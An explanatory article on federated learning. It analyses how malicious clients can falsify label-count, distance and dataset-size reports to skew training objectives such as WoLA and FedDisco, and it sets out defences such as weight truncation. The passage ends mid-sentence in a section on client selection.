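# False label reports in federated learning: how malicious clients exploit shared label distributions, and how training can be defended

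## Why would a federated server ask clients for their label counts?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate holders. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had mobile phones in mind, whose data is useful for training but often too private or too bulky to copy to a data centre. Hospitals face a similar difficulty because privacy law makes it hard to pool patient records across institutions. In both settings, the data holders, called clients, send updates to a central server, which combines them into one model.

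When the task is to classify images, some training methods need the total number of images in each class across all clients. The server can't count them itself because it never sees the data, so it asks each client for a label report, a count of the client's examples in each class. A malicious client can send false counts.

### One round of training

At the start of a round the server sends the current parameters of the model Φ to all n clients. Client i holds N_i examples, each of them a pair (x, y), where x is an input such as an image and y is its label, one of C classes. The client runs the model on its own examples and scores each prediction with a loss function ℓ, which is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. Its local loss is the average over its examples:

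L_i = (1/N_i) Σ ℓ(y, Φ(x))

The client then computes the gradient ∇L_i and sends it to the server. This vector has one entry per parameter and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The server aggregates the n gradients, in the simplest case by averaging them, and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Then it broadcasts the new parameters and the next round begins. Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025) ran 800 or 2,000 such rounds per experiment in *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity*, whose method is discussed at length below.

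In practice, a client usually computes its gradient on a small random batch of its data. In Federated Averaging, a common variant, the client takes several steps on its own before it returns the total change in the parameters.

### Uneven labels in real clinics

The label distribution p_i of client i lists the share of its examples in each class. If N_i^c of its N_i examples belong to class c, that share is p_i^c = N_i^c / N_i. The global label distribution p lists the same shares for all honest clients' data combined. Label skew means that p_i differs between clients while the examples within each class follow the same distribution everywhere. For example, moles may make up a larger share of one clinic's data than another's, while a mole is equally likely to have a given appearance in both.

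FedISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, has naturally occurring skew. *FLamby* (Ogier du Terrail, Ayed and colleagues, 2022) divided 23,247 images among six clients by where the clinics took them and with which machine. *Federated Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification under Mixed Skew* (Leclercq, Bougleux and colleagues, 2026) gives each client's class shares but numbers the classes without naming them, so the names below follow the numbering in *Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision Foundation Models for Healthcare* (2025). The clinics can be identified from the client sizes.

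| Client | Images | Melanoma | Ordinary mole | Basal cell carcinoma | Benign keratosis | Other four classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 12,413 | 22.6% | 34.0% | 22.7% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Vienna, MoleMax HD | 3,954 | 0.6% | 94.1% | 0.1% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Vienna, DermLite FOTO | 3,359 | 19.8% | 54.6% | 6.5% | 14.1% | 5.0% |
| Queensland | 2,258 | 15.3% | 35.9% | 12.3% | 22.5% | 14.1% |
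| New York | 814 | 25.3% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% |
| Vienna, Heine Dermaphot | 437 | 16.5% | 78.6% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

The client with 94.1% of its images in one class is a single machine in a Viennese hospital department. Two other machines in the same department are separate clients with quite different shares. The New York client has no images in five of the eight classes.

Such clients do not always gain from training together. Leclercq and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the share of images classified correctly in each class, averaged over the classes. The New York client reached 64.2% when it trained alone and 23.6% with Federated Averaging, while the smallest Viennese client rose from 35.7% to 55.6%. Different label distributions alone cannot explain these results, because the clinics also use different cameras and procedures, and images of the same class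 look somewhat different across clinics. Leclercq and colleagues call this combination mixed skew. The derivations below assume pure label skew, which is a simplification.

### Clients that may send anything

A Byzantine client is one that may send anything, through malice or malfunction. Erbani and colleagues assume that the server is trustworthy and that f of the n clients are Byzantine, with f < n/2. They also assume that the Byzantine clients know every update the honest clients compute and, where clients report their labels, every honest report. Few real attackers would know this much, but the assumption is deliberately generous because a defence that holds against an all-knowing attacker should also hold against a less informed one.

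Under this threat, the server aims to train the model that the honest clients would have trained by themselves. Formally, it looks for parameters at which the gradient of L = Σ (N_i/N) L_i is zero, where the sum covers only honest clients and N is the total number of examples they hold. The global distribution p also excludes any data held by Byzantine clients.

The threat is more realistic in some federations than in others. Leclercq and colleagues describe a group of hospitals as a small number of trustworthy parties. In a federation of thousands of phones, nobody can vouch for every participant.

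A server that expects Byzantine clients cannot simply average the updates it receives, because one client could move the average anywhere by sending a large enough vector. The server has to discount updates that lie far from the others. But an honest clinic with unusual patients also sends such updates, and a simple rearrangement of the gradient shows how far from the others they lie.

### Why honest gradients disagree

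The gradient ∇L_i is an average over examples, so the client may as well group the examples by class before it averages. Let μ_i^c be the mean gradient over client i's examples of class c. Then

∇L_i = Σ_c (N_i^c / N_i) μ_i^c = Σ_c p_i^c μ_i^c

This is exact. Now suppose that examples of class c look alike everywhere and that client i has plenty of them. Its mean μ_i^c will then be close to μ^c, the mean gradient of class c over all the honest data, and

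∇L_i ≈ Σ_c p_i^c μ^c

The class gradients μ^c are the same for everybody. Only the shares in front of them vary, and the difference between two honest clients comes to

∇L_i − ∇L_j ≈ Σ_c (p_i^c − p_j^c) μ^c

If all the class gradients were equal, this difference would be zero, because each client's shares add up to one. Uneven labels therefore create a difference only where the class gradients differ.

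Erbani and colleagues tested whether different classes produce conflicting gradients on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements from three species. They trained a shallow network without any clients and computed a separate gradient for each species at every step. The angles between these gradients often exceeded 90 degrees, and two of the species had nearly opposite gradients at times, although the network eventually classified the flowers well. One small dataset is weak evidence about deep image models, but Erbani and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar observations. One would also expect the effect, because a classifier has to lower the scores of the other classes to raise the score of one.

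Erbani and colleagues prove that the gap between the gradients of clients with different class mixes remains even as the number of examples grows without limit. Each client's gradient converges to the expected gradient for its own mix.

### The WoLA loss

Their answer is the Worker Label Alignment loss, or WoLA ("worker" is their word for a client). Before training, the server sends every client the same label distribution q, the training objective. Client i then multiplies the loss on each example of class y by q^y / p_i^y:

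WL_i = (1/N_i) Σ (q^y / p_i^y) ℓ(y, Φ(x))

A class that is rarer at the client than in q gets a weight above one, and a class that is more common gets a weight below one. Grouping by class again shows what this does to the gradient. All of client i's examples of class c carry the weight q^c / p_i^c, and they make up a share p_i^c of its data, so

∇WL_i = Σ_c p_i^c (q^c / p_i^c) μ_i^c = Σ_c q^c μ_i^c ≈ Σ_c q^c μ^c

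The client's own shares have cancelled. Whatever mix of classes an honest client holds, it now sends roughly the same vector as every other honest client. (A Byzantine client is under no obligation to use the weights, or to compute a gradient at all.)

Erbani and colleagues give an example with three clients who hold pictures of dogs, flowers and frogs, under a uniform objective q = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The third client has shares of 1/6, 1/6 and 4/6, so its weights are 1/3 ÷ 1/6 = 2 for dogs, 2 for flowers and 1/3 ÷ 4/6 = 1/2 for frogs. If it holds six pictures, the single dog and the single flower each count as two pictures, and the four frogs together also count as two.

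We can extend the example to gradients with made-up numbers. The model has two parameters, and the class gradients are (1, 0) for dogs, (0, 1) for flowers and (−1, 0) for frogs.

| Client | Shares (dog, flower, frog) | WoLA weights | Gradient, ordinary loss | Gradient, WoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 1, 2 | (1/3, 1/3) | (0, 1/3) |
| 2 | 2/6, 2/6, 2/6 | 1, 1, 1 | (0, 1/3) | (0, 1/3) |
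| 3 | 1/6, 1/6, 4/6 | 2, 2, 1/2 | (−1/2, 1/6) | (0, 1/3) |

Under the ordinary loss, the gradients of clients 1 and 3 lie about 117 degrees apart, though both clients are honest. Under WoLA, all three clients' gradients coincide, so a fourth client that sent a different one would stand out.

With a uniform q, the clients agree on a direction, but as a side effect it differs from the one their pooled data would give. If the three clients in the example are of equal size, their pooled shares are 6/18, 5/18 and 7/18, so there are slightly more frogs than dogs. The average of the ordinary gradients is (−1/18, 5/18), which leans towards the frogs, while the WoLA average is (0, 6/18), which does not.

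The two averages match when q = p. The ordinary average over honest clients is Σ_i (N_i/N) Σ_c p_i^c μ^c. Because the clients' label shares, weighted by client size, add up to the global shares, this equals Σ_c p^c μ^c, which is the WoLA gradient with q = p. So a server that knows p can align its honest clients' gradients without changing the model they train towards. In experiments without Byzantine clients, Erbani and colleagues found that the two losses gave similar accuracy, though WoLA was slightly less accurate on one dataset under heavy skew.

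### Where the cancellation is imperfect

The approximation μ_i^c ≈ μ^c needs a decent number of examples of each class at each client, which real clients may not have. Weighting the clients in the FedISIC table by size gives global shares of about 49% for ordinary moles and 18% for melanoma. With q set to these values, the MoleMax client in Vienna would have to weight each melanoma image by about 30 (0.177 ÷ 0.006) and each mole by about 0.5. Some two dozen images would then supply 18% of the objective. In random batches of 128, the size Erbani and colleagues used in their experiments, a little under half would contain no melanoma, and in the others one or two images would dominate. The client's updates would be right on average but very noisy from round to round. Erbani and colleagues average gradients over successive rounds to reduce this kind of noise, and they expect WoLA to work best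 when clients compute gradients on all their data.

Reweighting cannot supply gradients for a class that a client lacks entirely. For such a class, the weight q^y / p_i^y requires division by zero. Erbani and colleagues say this is harmless because no example needs the weight. The loss can still be computed, but the gradient lacks that class's term. The New York client holds only melanomas, moles and benign keratoses, which make up about 77% of the pooled labels, so its WoLA gradient would lack the other 23% of the objective. The proof that honest gradients converge divides by the probability that an example belongs to class c and to client i, so it covers only clients that hold every class in q.

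### An earlier version of the same weight

WoLA's central ratio predates the 2025 paper. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2020), in *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution*, proposed a method called FedIR that multiplies each example's loss by p(y) / q_k(y), where p is the target distribution and q_k is the distribution of client k. This is the same weight that WoLA uses, with the letters p and q swapped. They derived it using importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. The full weight is the ratio of the probability of the pair (x, y) under the target to its probability at the client. If images within each class have the same distribution at the client as under the target, that ratio reduces to the ratio of class shares.

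FedIR differs from WoLA only in dividing each batch's weighted loss by the sum of the weights, so that the weighting does not change the effective step size. If a client holds every class, the WoLA weights average to one over its full dataset, and the two losses over that dataset are identical. For the New York client, FedIR would scale the remaining 77% of the objective back up to 100%, whereas WoLA would not, so its gradient would be smaller.

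The methods differ more in purpose than in formula. Hsu and colleagues wanted better accuracy from phones with unusual photographs, and did not consider attackers. Their method, FedIR, had mixed results. On a landmark-recognition dataset with 1,262 users, it raised the accuracy of Federated Averaging after 5,000 rounds by about two percentage points, for instance from 49.7% to 51.7% with ten clients per round. On a dataset of plant and animal photographs, it helped in one of four configurations and slightly lowered accuracy in the other three. Neither dataset tests the cancellation cleanly, because the average user lacked nearly every class, with about 130 photographs for 2,028 landmarks in the first dataset and about 13 photographs for 1,203 species in the second.

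The weighting formula appeared earlier in FedIR, which Erbani and colleagues do not cite. They claim novelty for using a loss function to strengthen a federation against Byzantine clients when data is uneven, and FedIR does not contradict that claim.

### Where the server gets q

A client can compute the denominator p_i^y by counting its own examples, without telling anyone the result. FedIR's privacy argument depends on this. Each client's class proportions stay on its device, and the server sends out only the target, one number per class. Hsu and colleagues take the target from something the server already has, such as a validation dataset. This leaves open what a server does when it has no such dataset.

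Erbani and colleagues name three sources for q, one of which is prior knowledge. For tumour detection in MRI scans or crop recognition from satellite images, they suggest that national statistics could stand in for the label distribution. This requires nothing from the clients, but national statistics describe patients or fields, while a clinic's archive depends on what its staff chose to photograph. In FedISIC, melanoma makes up 0.6% of the images from one machine in the Viennese department and 19.8% from another.

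The clients can also agree on an objective that doesn't depend on the actual label frequencies. A social network might give extra weight to hateful posts because they are rare and important, a medical federation might do the same for rare diseases, and the developers of a recruitment system might weight all classes equally to avoid bias. If q is agreed in this way, there is no report to falsify. However, WoLA is guaranteed to train towards the same model as the ordinary loss only when q = p, so agreeing on a different q gives up that guarantee, sometimes intentionally.

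The remaining source is the clients themselves. Before training starts, each client sends its label distribution to the server, which combines the reports into an estimate of p and broadcasts the result as q. Counts are better than shares for this estimate. In FedISIC, ordinary moles make up 49% of the pooled images, but the plain average of the six clients' shares is 58%, because it gives the small Viennese clients as much weight as Barcelona. This difference does not arise in Erbani and colleagues' experiments, where every client has a dataset of the same size.

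Designers of federated systems sometimes assume that the pooled label counts are available. The standard training recipe for FedISIC weights each class by the inverse of its share in the pooled data, and Ogier du Terrail and colleagues assume that all clients have these weights. In a working federation, someone would first have to collect the counts to compute the weights.

Erbani and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks of collecting label counts. The reports reveal something about each client's data, which matters less if the server is trustworthy, as they assume. They also let Byzantine clients lie about their labels as well as their gradients. The server computes q once, before the first round, so a false report that it accepts affects every round.

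## How does a false label report change what the model learns?

The attack takes one message from each malicious client. Honest clients report their true shares, the f Byzantine clients report whatever they like, and the server averages all n reports into the training objective q. If u is the average of the honest reports and v is the average of the false ones, then

q = ((n − f)/n) u + (f/n) v

Every honest client uses this q in its WoLA weights. Its own class mix still cancels because it uses its true shares, so its gradient is about Σ_c q^c μ^c. Without the false reports, the gradient would have been about Σ_c u^c μ^c, where u equals the global distribution p if all clients hold the same number of examples.

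In the example of three clients with pictures of dogs, flowers and frogs, the average shares are 6/18, 5/18 and 7/18, and the made-up class gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). If a fourth client joins and reports that it holds only dogs, the objective becomes q = (0.50, 0.21, 0.29). All three honest clients then train as though half of all pictures showed dogs, and send (0.21, 0.21) instead of (−0.06, 0.28).

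To guard against Byzantine clients, a server combines the gradients with a robust aggregation rule, which limits the effect of vectors that lie far from the rest. The rule doesn't help here because the honest gradients coincide and the fourth client can send (0.21, 0.21) too, which makes its updates indistinguishable from the others. Even a rule that always returned the exact average of the honest gradients would return the wrong vector in every round. Better alignment doesn't help either, because WoLA aligns honest clients with whatever q they receive.

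### How far the objective can move

Erbani and colleagues measure the distortion of q by its L1 distance from u, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all classes. They state that

‖q − u‖₁ ≤ (f/n)(2 − 2u^min)

where u^min is the smallest class share in the honest average. To prove this, subtract u from both sides of the formula for q, which gives q − u = (f/n)(v − u). It remains to bound the distance between v and u. Any two numbers satisfy |a − b| = a + b − 2 min(a, b). The shares in u add up to one, as do those in v, so summing over the classes gives

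‖v − u‖₁ = 2 − 2 Σ_c min(u^c, v^c)

The sum on the right is the overlap between the two distributions, and the distance is largest when the overlap is smallest. For two numbers between 0 and 1, the smaller is never less than their product. Therefore

Σ_c min(u^c, v^c) ≥ Σ_c u^c v^c ≥ u^min Σ_c v^c = u^min

and the bound follows. If every liar reports 100% for the rarest class, the overlap is exactly u^min, so no attack on the average can move q further.

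Erbani and colleagues prove the bound differently, but their proof wrongly assumes that the overlap is at least as large as the smaller of the two distributions' largest entries. For u = (0.9, 0.1) and v = (0.1, 0.9), both largest entries are 0.9, but the overlap is 0.2. The appendix also mistakenly defines q as the sum of the reports, without dividing by n. The bound is correct despite both errors.

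Erbani and colleagues use 17 clients in all their experiments. If four of them falsely report that all their examples belong to the rarest class, which makes up 2% of the honest average, its share in q becomes (13 × 0.02 + 4 × 1)/17, or about 25%. The L1 shift is (4/17) × 1.96, or about 0.46. An honest client with 5% of its examples in this class should weight each of them by 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, but now weights them by 0.25/0.05 = 5. With eight liars, the most that f < n/2 allows, the class's share would reach 48%.

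Malicious clients have much less power to make the model neglect a class. They can report a share of zero, but the honest reports still count, so four malicious clients among 17 can only reduce a class to 13/17 of its proper share. A class at 18% would fall to about 14%.

The L1 distance treats all classes alike, whereas training depends on their gradients. If all liars name class k, the honest clients' common gradient moves by (f/n) ‖μ^k − ḡ‖, where ḡ = Σ_c u^c μ^c is the gradient they would otherwise have sent. The class that moves it furthest is the one whose gradient lies furthest from ḡ, and this may not be the rarest class. The dog, flower and frog example shows the difference:

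| The fourth client reports | Objective q (dog, flower, frog) | Gradient from each honest client | L1 shift of q | Shift of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The honest average | 0.33, 0.28, 0.39 | (−0.06, 0.28) | 0 | 0 |
| Only dogs | 0.50, 0.21, 0.29 | (0.21, 0.21) | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Only flowers | 0.25, 0.46, 0.29 | (−0.04, 0.46) | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Only frogs | 0.25, 0.21, 0.54 | (−0.29, 0.21) | 0.31 | 0.25 |

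Reporting only flowers, the rarest class, moves q the most but changes the gradient the least. Erbani and colleagues call their attack a worst case, but they prove this only for the label distribution. A different false report might reduce the model's accuracy more.

### What the finished model does differently

The effect of a distorted q on predictions can be calculated for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss and the one used in these experiments. Given plentiful data and a flexible enough model, training under WoLA leads to a classifier whose output for class c is proportional to q^c times the probability of that image given class c. This is Bayes' rule with q in place of the real class frequencies.

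In the 17-client example, the rare class has 12.5 times its proper share and every other class has 0.76 times its own. The model's odds for the rare class against all others combined therefore rise by a factor of 12.5/0.76, or about 16. An image whose correct probability of belonging to the rare class is 6% now gets 51%. The model will find more of the true rare cases but will also raise many false alarms.

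A federation may choose to give a rare class extra weight, but the attack changes the weights without the honest clients' agreement. The calculation describes an ideal end point, so the weights may have less effect on a network that stops training early or has nearly memorised its images.

### Counts give one liar more power than shares

When clients differ in size, pooling their raw counts estimates p better than averaging their shares, but it also removes the limit on how far one lying client can shift the estimate. If 13 honest clients each have 1,000 examples, 2% of them from the rare class, and one malicious client claims to have 1,000,000 examples of that class, the pooled share of the class is 1,000,260/1,013,000, or about 99%. If the server averaged the 14 clients' shares instead, the malicious client could raise the class's share only to 9%.

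A liar can distort the pooled share with a less conspicuous claim. If it reports 4,000 rare examples, the pooled share becomes 4,260/17,000, or 25%. Under averaging, it took four liars to reach that share. A client four times as large as the others would not be unusual in many federations. In FedISIC, Barcelona has 28 times as many images as the smallest Viennese client.

A malicious client that knows the honest counts can even choose the whole pooled distribution. For any target t that gives every class a positive share, the client picks a total T large enough that T·t^c is at least the honest count N^c in each class, and then reports T·t^c − N^c examples of class c. The pooled counts then match t exactly. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) gives the same argument for model updates. If the server combines updates linearly, one client can cancel everyone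 else's contribution and substitute its own. A client that reports a vector of shares instead of counts cannot do this, because the shares cannot be negative and must add up to one.

Averaging shares instead gives small clients that lie too much influence. The smallest FedISIC client holds about 2% of the images but would supply a sixth of q. If the server knew the clients' true sizes and weighted their shares by size, a lie from this client could shift at most 2% of the total weight to another class.

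Erbani and colleagues analyse and test only lies about shares. The calculations for raw counts show what is arithmetically possible, but the paper's experiments do not test it.

### Classes that an honest client lacks

A client with no examples of class r sends a gradient that lacks the term q^r μ^r, and false reports can make this missing term large. In the 17-client example, the attack lowers the sum of the client's remaining weights from 0.98 to 0.75, which shrinks its gradient.

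The proof that WoLA aligns honest gradients does not cover such clients. Without the attack, the gap between their gradients and those of clients that hold class r would be 0.02 μ^r, which may be small enough to ignore. The false reports widen this gap to 0.25 μ^r.

Gradient dissimilarity, a common measure of disagreement among honest clients, is the mean squared distance between their gradients and the average of those gradients. If a fraction h of the honest clients holds class r, and the gradients otherwise agree, the dissimilarity equals h(1 − h)(q^r)² ‖μ^r‖². Multiplying q^r by 12.5 therefore multiplies the dissimilarity by about 156. If only two or three clients hold the class, their gradients become outliers, and a robust aggregation rule may discard them. The model would then learn little about the class, even though q gives it more weight.

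False reports also add to the noise from clients with very few examples of the class. Suppose the smallest FedISIC client reports that all its images show basal cell carcinoma. Averaging the six clients' shares then puts this class at 24% of q, compared with an average of 8% across the five honest clients. The MoleMax client in Vienna has about four such images among its 3,954, so it would have to weight each one by roughly 240 instead of roughly 80. Only about one in eight of its batches of 128 images would contain any of the four. A single such image would count for nearly twice as much as an entire batch normally does.

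If no honest client holds class r, u^min is zero and the L1 bound reaches its maximum, 2f/n, but falsely reporting that class is almost harmless under averaging. With four liars, every real class keeps 13/17 of its share, so the honest gradients still point in the right direction and are only 24% shorter. With pooled counts, a claim of 1,000,000 examples of the missing class would shorten them to 1.3% of their proper length. At the same learning rate, 2,000 rounds would then achieve roughly as much as 26 normal ones.

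In the extreme case, q falls wholly on a class that no honest client holds. Every honest example then has weight zero, so the honest gradients vanish and any update the loss still produces must come from the Byzantine clients. FedIR divides by the sum of the weights, which would restore the gradients to full length in milder cases, where all the weights have shrunk by the same factor, but cannot help when every weight is zero.

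### Label flipping and false gradients

Label flipping differs from a false label report because it changes the training data. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, studied malicious clients that relabel all their examples of one class as another, for instance dogs as cats, and then follow the training procedure correctly. Other tests change every label. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) turns label l into 9 − l on datasets with ten classes, and *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) shifts each label by a fixed number of places.

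In each case, the malicious client computes a gradient on wrong labels and the honest clients compute correct ones. A false label report has the reverse effect, because it changes the honest clients' gradients and the liar needs no mislabelled data, or indeed any data. (The two can overlap. A client that flips its labels and then counts them will also send a false report, though probably a less extreme one.)

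A false report also keeps its effect after the malicious client has left, for as long as the server keeps using the same q, whereas the effect of relabelled training data can fade. Tolpegin and colleagues simulated 50 clients, of which the server chose five in each of 200 rounds. When 40% of the clients relabelled dogs as cats, the model no longer recognised any dogs, while overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. But when the malicious clients took part only in the first 75 rounds, the model recovered quickly and ended with roughly the same recall as an unpoisoned one, although a few runs needed 50 to 100 extra rounds.

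Flipped labels also leave traces in the updates. Tolpegin and colleagues took the parameters connected to the output for the attacked class and reduced them to two dimensions. The updates from malicious clients formed a visibly separate cluster, even when only 2% of clients were malicious. The setting was favourable because all clients drew their data from the same distribution, which made honest updates similar. The method also relies on malicious updates differing from honest ones, and a client that lies only in its label report can still send honest updates.

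A client that sends false gradients can transmit any vector, regardless of its data. In the simplest version, called sign flipping, it sends the negative of its real gradient. False gradients include everything that label flipping can produce, so they are at least as powerful. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) found that data poisoning had limited success against robust aggregation rules, and attacked them with manipulated updates instead. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) likewise concludes that Byzantine failures harm a model's performance on new data more than poisoned data does. Neither comparison includes false label reports, which affect the model through a channel that robust aggregation rules don't protect.

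### Combining false reports with false gradients

An attacker can use both routes. Let R be the vector that the server obtains after robust aggregation, g_q the gradient on which the honest clients agree under the false objective, and g_u the one they would have sent under the true objective. The total error is

R − g_u = (R − g_q) + (g_q − g_u)

The first bracket is the error from false gradients, and a good aggregation rule keeps it small as long as the honest gradients lie close together. The second is the error from false label reports, and the rule has no effect on it. The attacker gains most when both errors point the same way. In the first example, the false report about dogs has already moved the honest gradients to (0.21, 0.21), and false gradients could push the aggregate a little further in the same direction. A Little Is Enough describes a suitable attack, which places the false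 gradients a limited number of standard deviations from the honest mean, where they are hard to tell from honest ones.

The reports can also make the false gradients more effective. Large weights on rare examples make honest updates noisier, and missing classes split them into groups. Both increase gradient dissimilarity and so give false gradients more room to hide. Erbani and colleagues measured it with and without false reports, in runs where the server combined the reports with a geometric median instead of an average. With the most uneven labels and eight Byzantine clients, the mean dissimilarity rose on all four datasets:

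| Dataset | True reports | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.68 | 2.24 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 1.51 | 2.17 |
| Purchase100 (shopping records) | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 0.87 | 1.09 |

With two or four Byzantine clients there was little difference. The figures for eight clients varied widely between runs, so they are only modest support for this mechanism. Every run with false reports also included an attack on the training updates, either false gradients or flipped labels, so the experiments can't show how much harm the reports would do alone.

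*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) tested a comparable combination in a different system, FedLAW, where the server keeps adjusting each client's weight. Of 200 clients, 40% sent reversed gradients with a little noise and also reported a falsely low loss to make their updates look useful. Their weights fell to zero at about round 22 when they reported the honest clients' average loss, and at about round 28 when they reported a lower one. The delay was short because the server kept comparing their gradients with everyone else's. A server that fixes q before training does not correct the weights in this way.

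## Where else can shared label statistics be misused?

A server can use clients' reports about their data for more than computing the training objective q. Some methods use reported label shares or dataset sizes to weight each update or choose which clients take part in a round, and a malicious client can falsify those reports too. Sharing accurate label statistics is also risky, because an attacker that learns them can use them to plan an attack.

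### Extra weight for balanced clients

Federated Averaging weights each client's update by the size of its dataset. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *FedDisco*, argue that size alone is a poor guide when labels are uneven. They divided CIFAR10 among ten clients and compared four clients of similar size. Those whose label distributions lay closer to the global one had trained better local models. FedDisco therefore gives client k the weight

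w_k ∝ max(0, s_k − a·d_k + b)

where s_k is the client's share of all examples, d_k is the distance between its label distribution and a target, and a and b are constants. The target is normally uniform. Each client computes its own d_k and sends it to the server once, in the first round.

A malicious client benefits from falsely reporting d_k = 0. The server cannot recompute the value because it never receives the label shares used to calculate it. Ye and colleagues describe withholding these shares as a privacy advantage.

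Suppose ten clients of equal size each hold five of the ten classes in equal amounts. The Euclidean distance between each client's label distribution and the uniform distribution is about 0.32. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, an honest client scores 0.1 − 0.16 + 0.1 = 0.04, while a client that falsely claims d_k = 0 scores 0.2. After normalisation, the dishonest client has 35% of the total weight instead of 10%. If the clients held only two classes each, the distance would be 0.63 and every honest score would be zero, so the dishonest client's update alone would determine the model. An operator who tried these constants on honest clients would see all the weights vanish and choose a smaller a. Ye and colleagues recommend constants in this range, but they mostly measured distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the percentages are only illustrative.

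If the server takes a plain average, a malicious client doesn't need a larger weight, because it can send a larger update instead. A false label report matters more when the server limits the length of updates or uses a robust aggregation rule that takes weights into account. Even then, the gain is limited because the distance used to compute the weight cannot be negative.

FedDisco also works with a target that follows the real global distribution. If the server built that target from label reports, a malicious client could falsify it in the same way as q, pulling the target towards the client's claimed distribution.

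With honest clients, adding FedDisco's weights to Federated Averaging raised accuracy from 68.5% to 70.1% on CIFAR10 and from 42.5% to about 51% on HAM10000, a dataset of skin-lesion images. None of the main experiments includes a client that lies about d_k.

### Claimed dataset sizes have no ceiling

FedDisco and Federated Averaging also rely on each client's dataset size, which the client usually reports itself. If the honest clients hold N examples and one liar claims M, the liar's weight in a size-weighted average is M/(N + M), which approaches 100% as M grows. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) describes two versions of this attack, one in which clients with very little data claim a normal amount and one in which clients with a normal amount claim far more. *Federated Learning* (2021), an overview of the field from a signal-processing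 perspective, points out that such a client corrupts both its own contribution and the way the server processes it.

*Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting* (Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler, 2020) tested whether robust aggregation helps. One task used the 60,000 training images of MNIST, divided very unevenly among 100 clients. The other was to predict the next character of text in Shakespeare's plays, with one client per speaker. In one test, a single attacker claimed 10 million examples, which on MNIST gives it more than 99% of the weight. In another, a tenth of the clients claimed a million examples each. The attackers sent the negative of the server's model or, on MNIST, trained on wrong labels.

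The server combined the updates with a weighted average, a median or a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. All three quickly lost accuracy when the server accepted the claimed sizes. The median failed because a weighted median returns the value with half the total weight on either side, and a client with more than half the weight always supplies that value.

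The server could ignore sizes and weight all clients equally. This removes the incentive to lie about them, but it reduced accuracy in the runs without attackers, especially with the median.

Portnoy and colleagues propose a compromise. The server replaces each claimed size n_i with min(n_i, U), where U is a cap. It assumes a maximum fraction of malicious clients and sets a limit on their combined share of the total weight. It then picks the largest U that keeps the clients with the biggest claims, up to that fraction, within the limit. For a weighted median, the limit has to be below one half.

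Suppose nine honest clients have 100, 100, 200, 200, 300, 300, 400, 500 and 900 examples, and a tenth client claims to have 1,000,000. Malicious clients may hold at most 25% of the weight.

| Rule | Weight of the largest honest client | Weight of the liar |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed sizes | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| Cap of 1,000 (allows for one liar) | 22.5% | 25% |
| Cap of 300 (allows for two liars) | 12.5% | 12.5% |
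| Equal weights | 10% | 10% |

A client gains nothing by exaggerating its claimed size beyond the cap. Guarding against more liars requires a lower cap, which discards more of the true information about honest clients. Portnoy and colleagues show that no other adjustment that respects the same limit changes the claimed sizes less in total than truncation does.

The experiments allowed for 10% malicious clients with at most 50% of the weight. Truncation does not make the plain average safe, but it withstood the attacks when combined with the median or the trimmed mean. Without attackers, these combinations performed about as well as they did with the full sizes.

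A server could use the same cap when it pools label counts. In the earlier example of 13 honest clients with 1,000 examples each, a liar that claimed a million examples of a rare class raised its pooled share from 2% to 99%. If no client may supply more than 10% of the pooled counts, the liar's count is cut to 1,444, and the rare class's share rises only to about 12%. More generally, if liars hold a share w of the weight after truncation, they can shift q by at most w(2 − 2u^min), where u is now the truncated honest average. Portnoy and colleagues tested truncation on aggregation weights but not on label counts, so the results here are only calculated.

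In a small federation, the cap can distort the pooled label distribution even when every client reports honestly. Barcelona holds 53% of the FedISIC images. If no client may exceed 25% of the capped total, the cap is about 3,430 images, and Barcelona counts for little more than a quarter of its true size. The pooled share of ordinary moles then rises from 49% to 57%.

A malicious client with a large dataset may not need to lie about its size. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) examines federations of a few hospitals. When one client, Northeast, attacked, weighting by sample size increased the damage by 2.2 to 7.6 points under every robust rule. The largest increase, from 6.9 to 14.5 points, occurred with the geometric median. For another attacker, the damage stayed at 3.0 points or less under two rules that first trim or select updates by the number of clients and then apply the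 size weights. However, a client that lied about its size and survived the first step could still dominate the second.

Some aggregation rules use clients' dataset sizes to judge updates as well as to weight them. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) sets a stricter threshold for clients with more data, because a gradient averaged over many examples should lie close to the others. Its guarantee requires malicious clients to be a small fraction of the federation and to hold a small fraction of the samples. If the server does not verify the sizes that clients report, a client might gain from under-reporting its size, because the rule then allows its update to deviate further.

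A server can also stop using claimed sizes and learn capped weights instead, as FedLAW does in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*.

### Which clients take part in a round

In large federations the server usually trains with only a few of the available clients in each round. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fed-CBS*, choose groups whose combined data is balanced. If g^c is the share of class c in a group's pooled data and there are C classes, they measure the imbalance as

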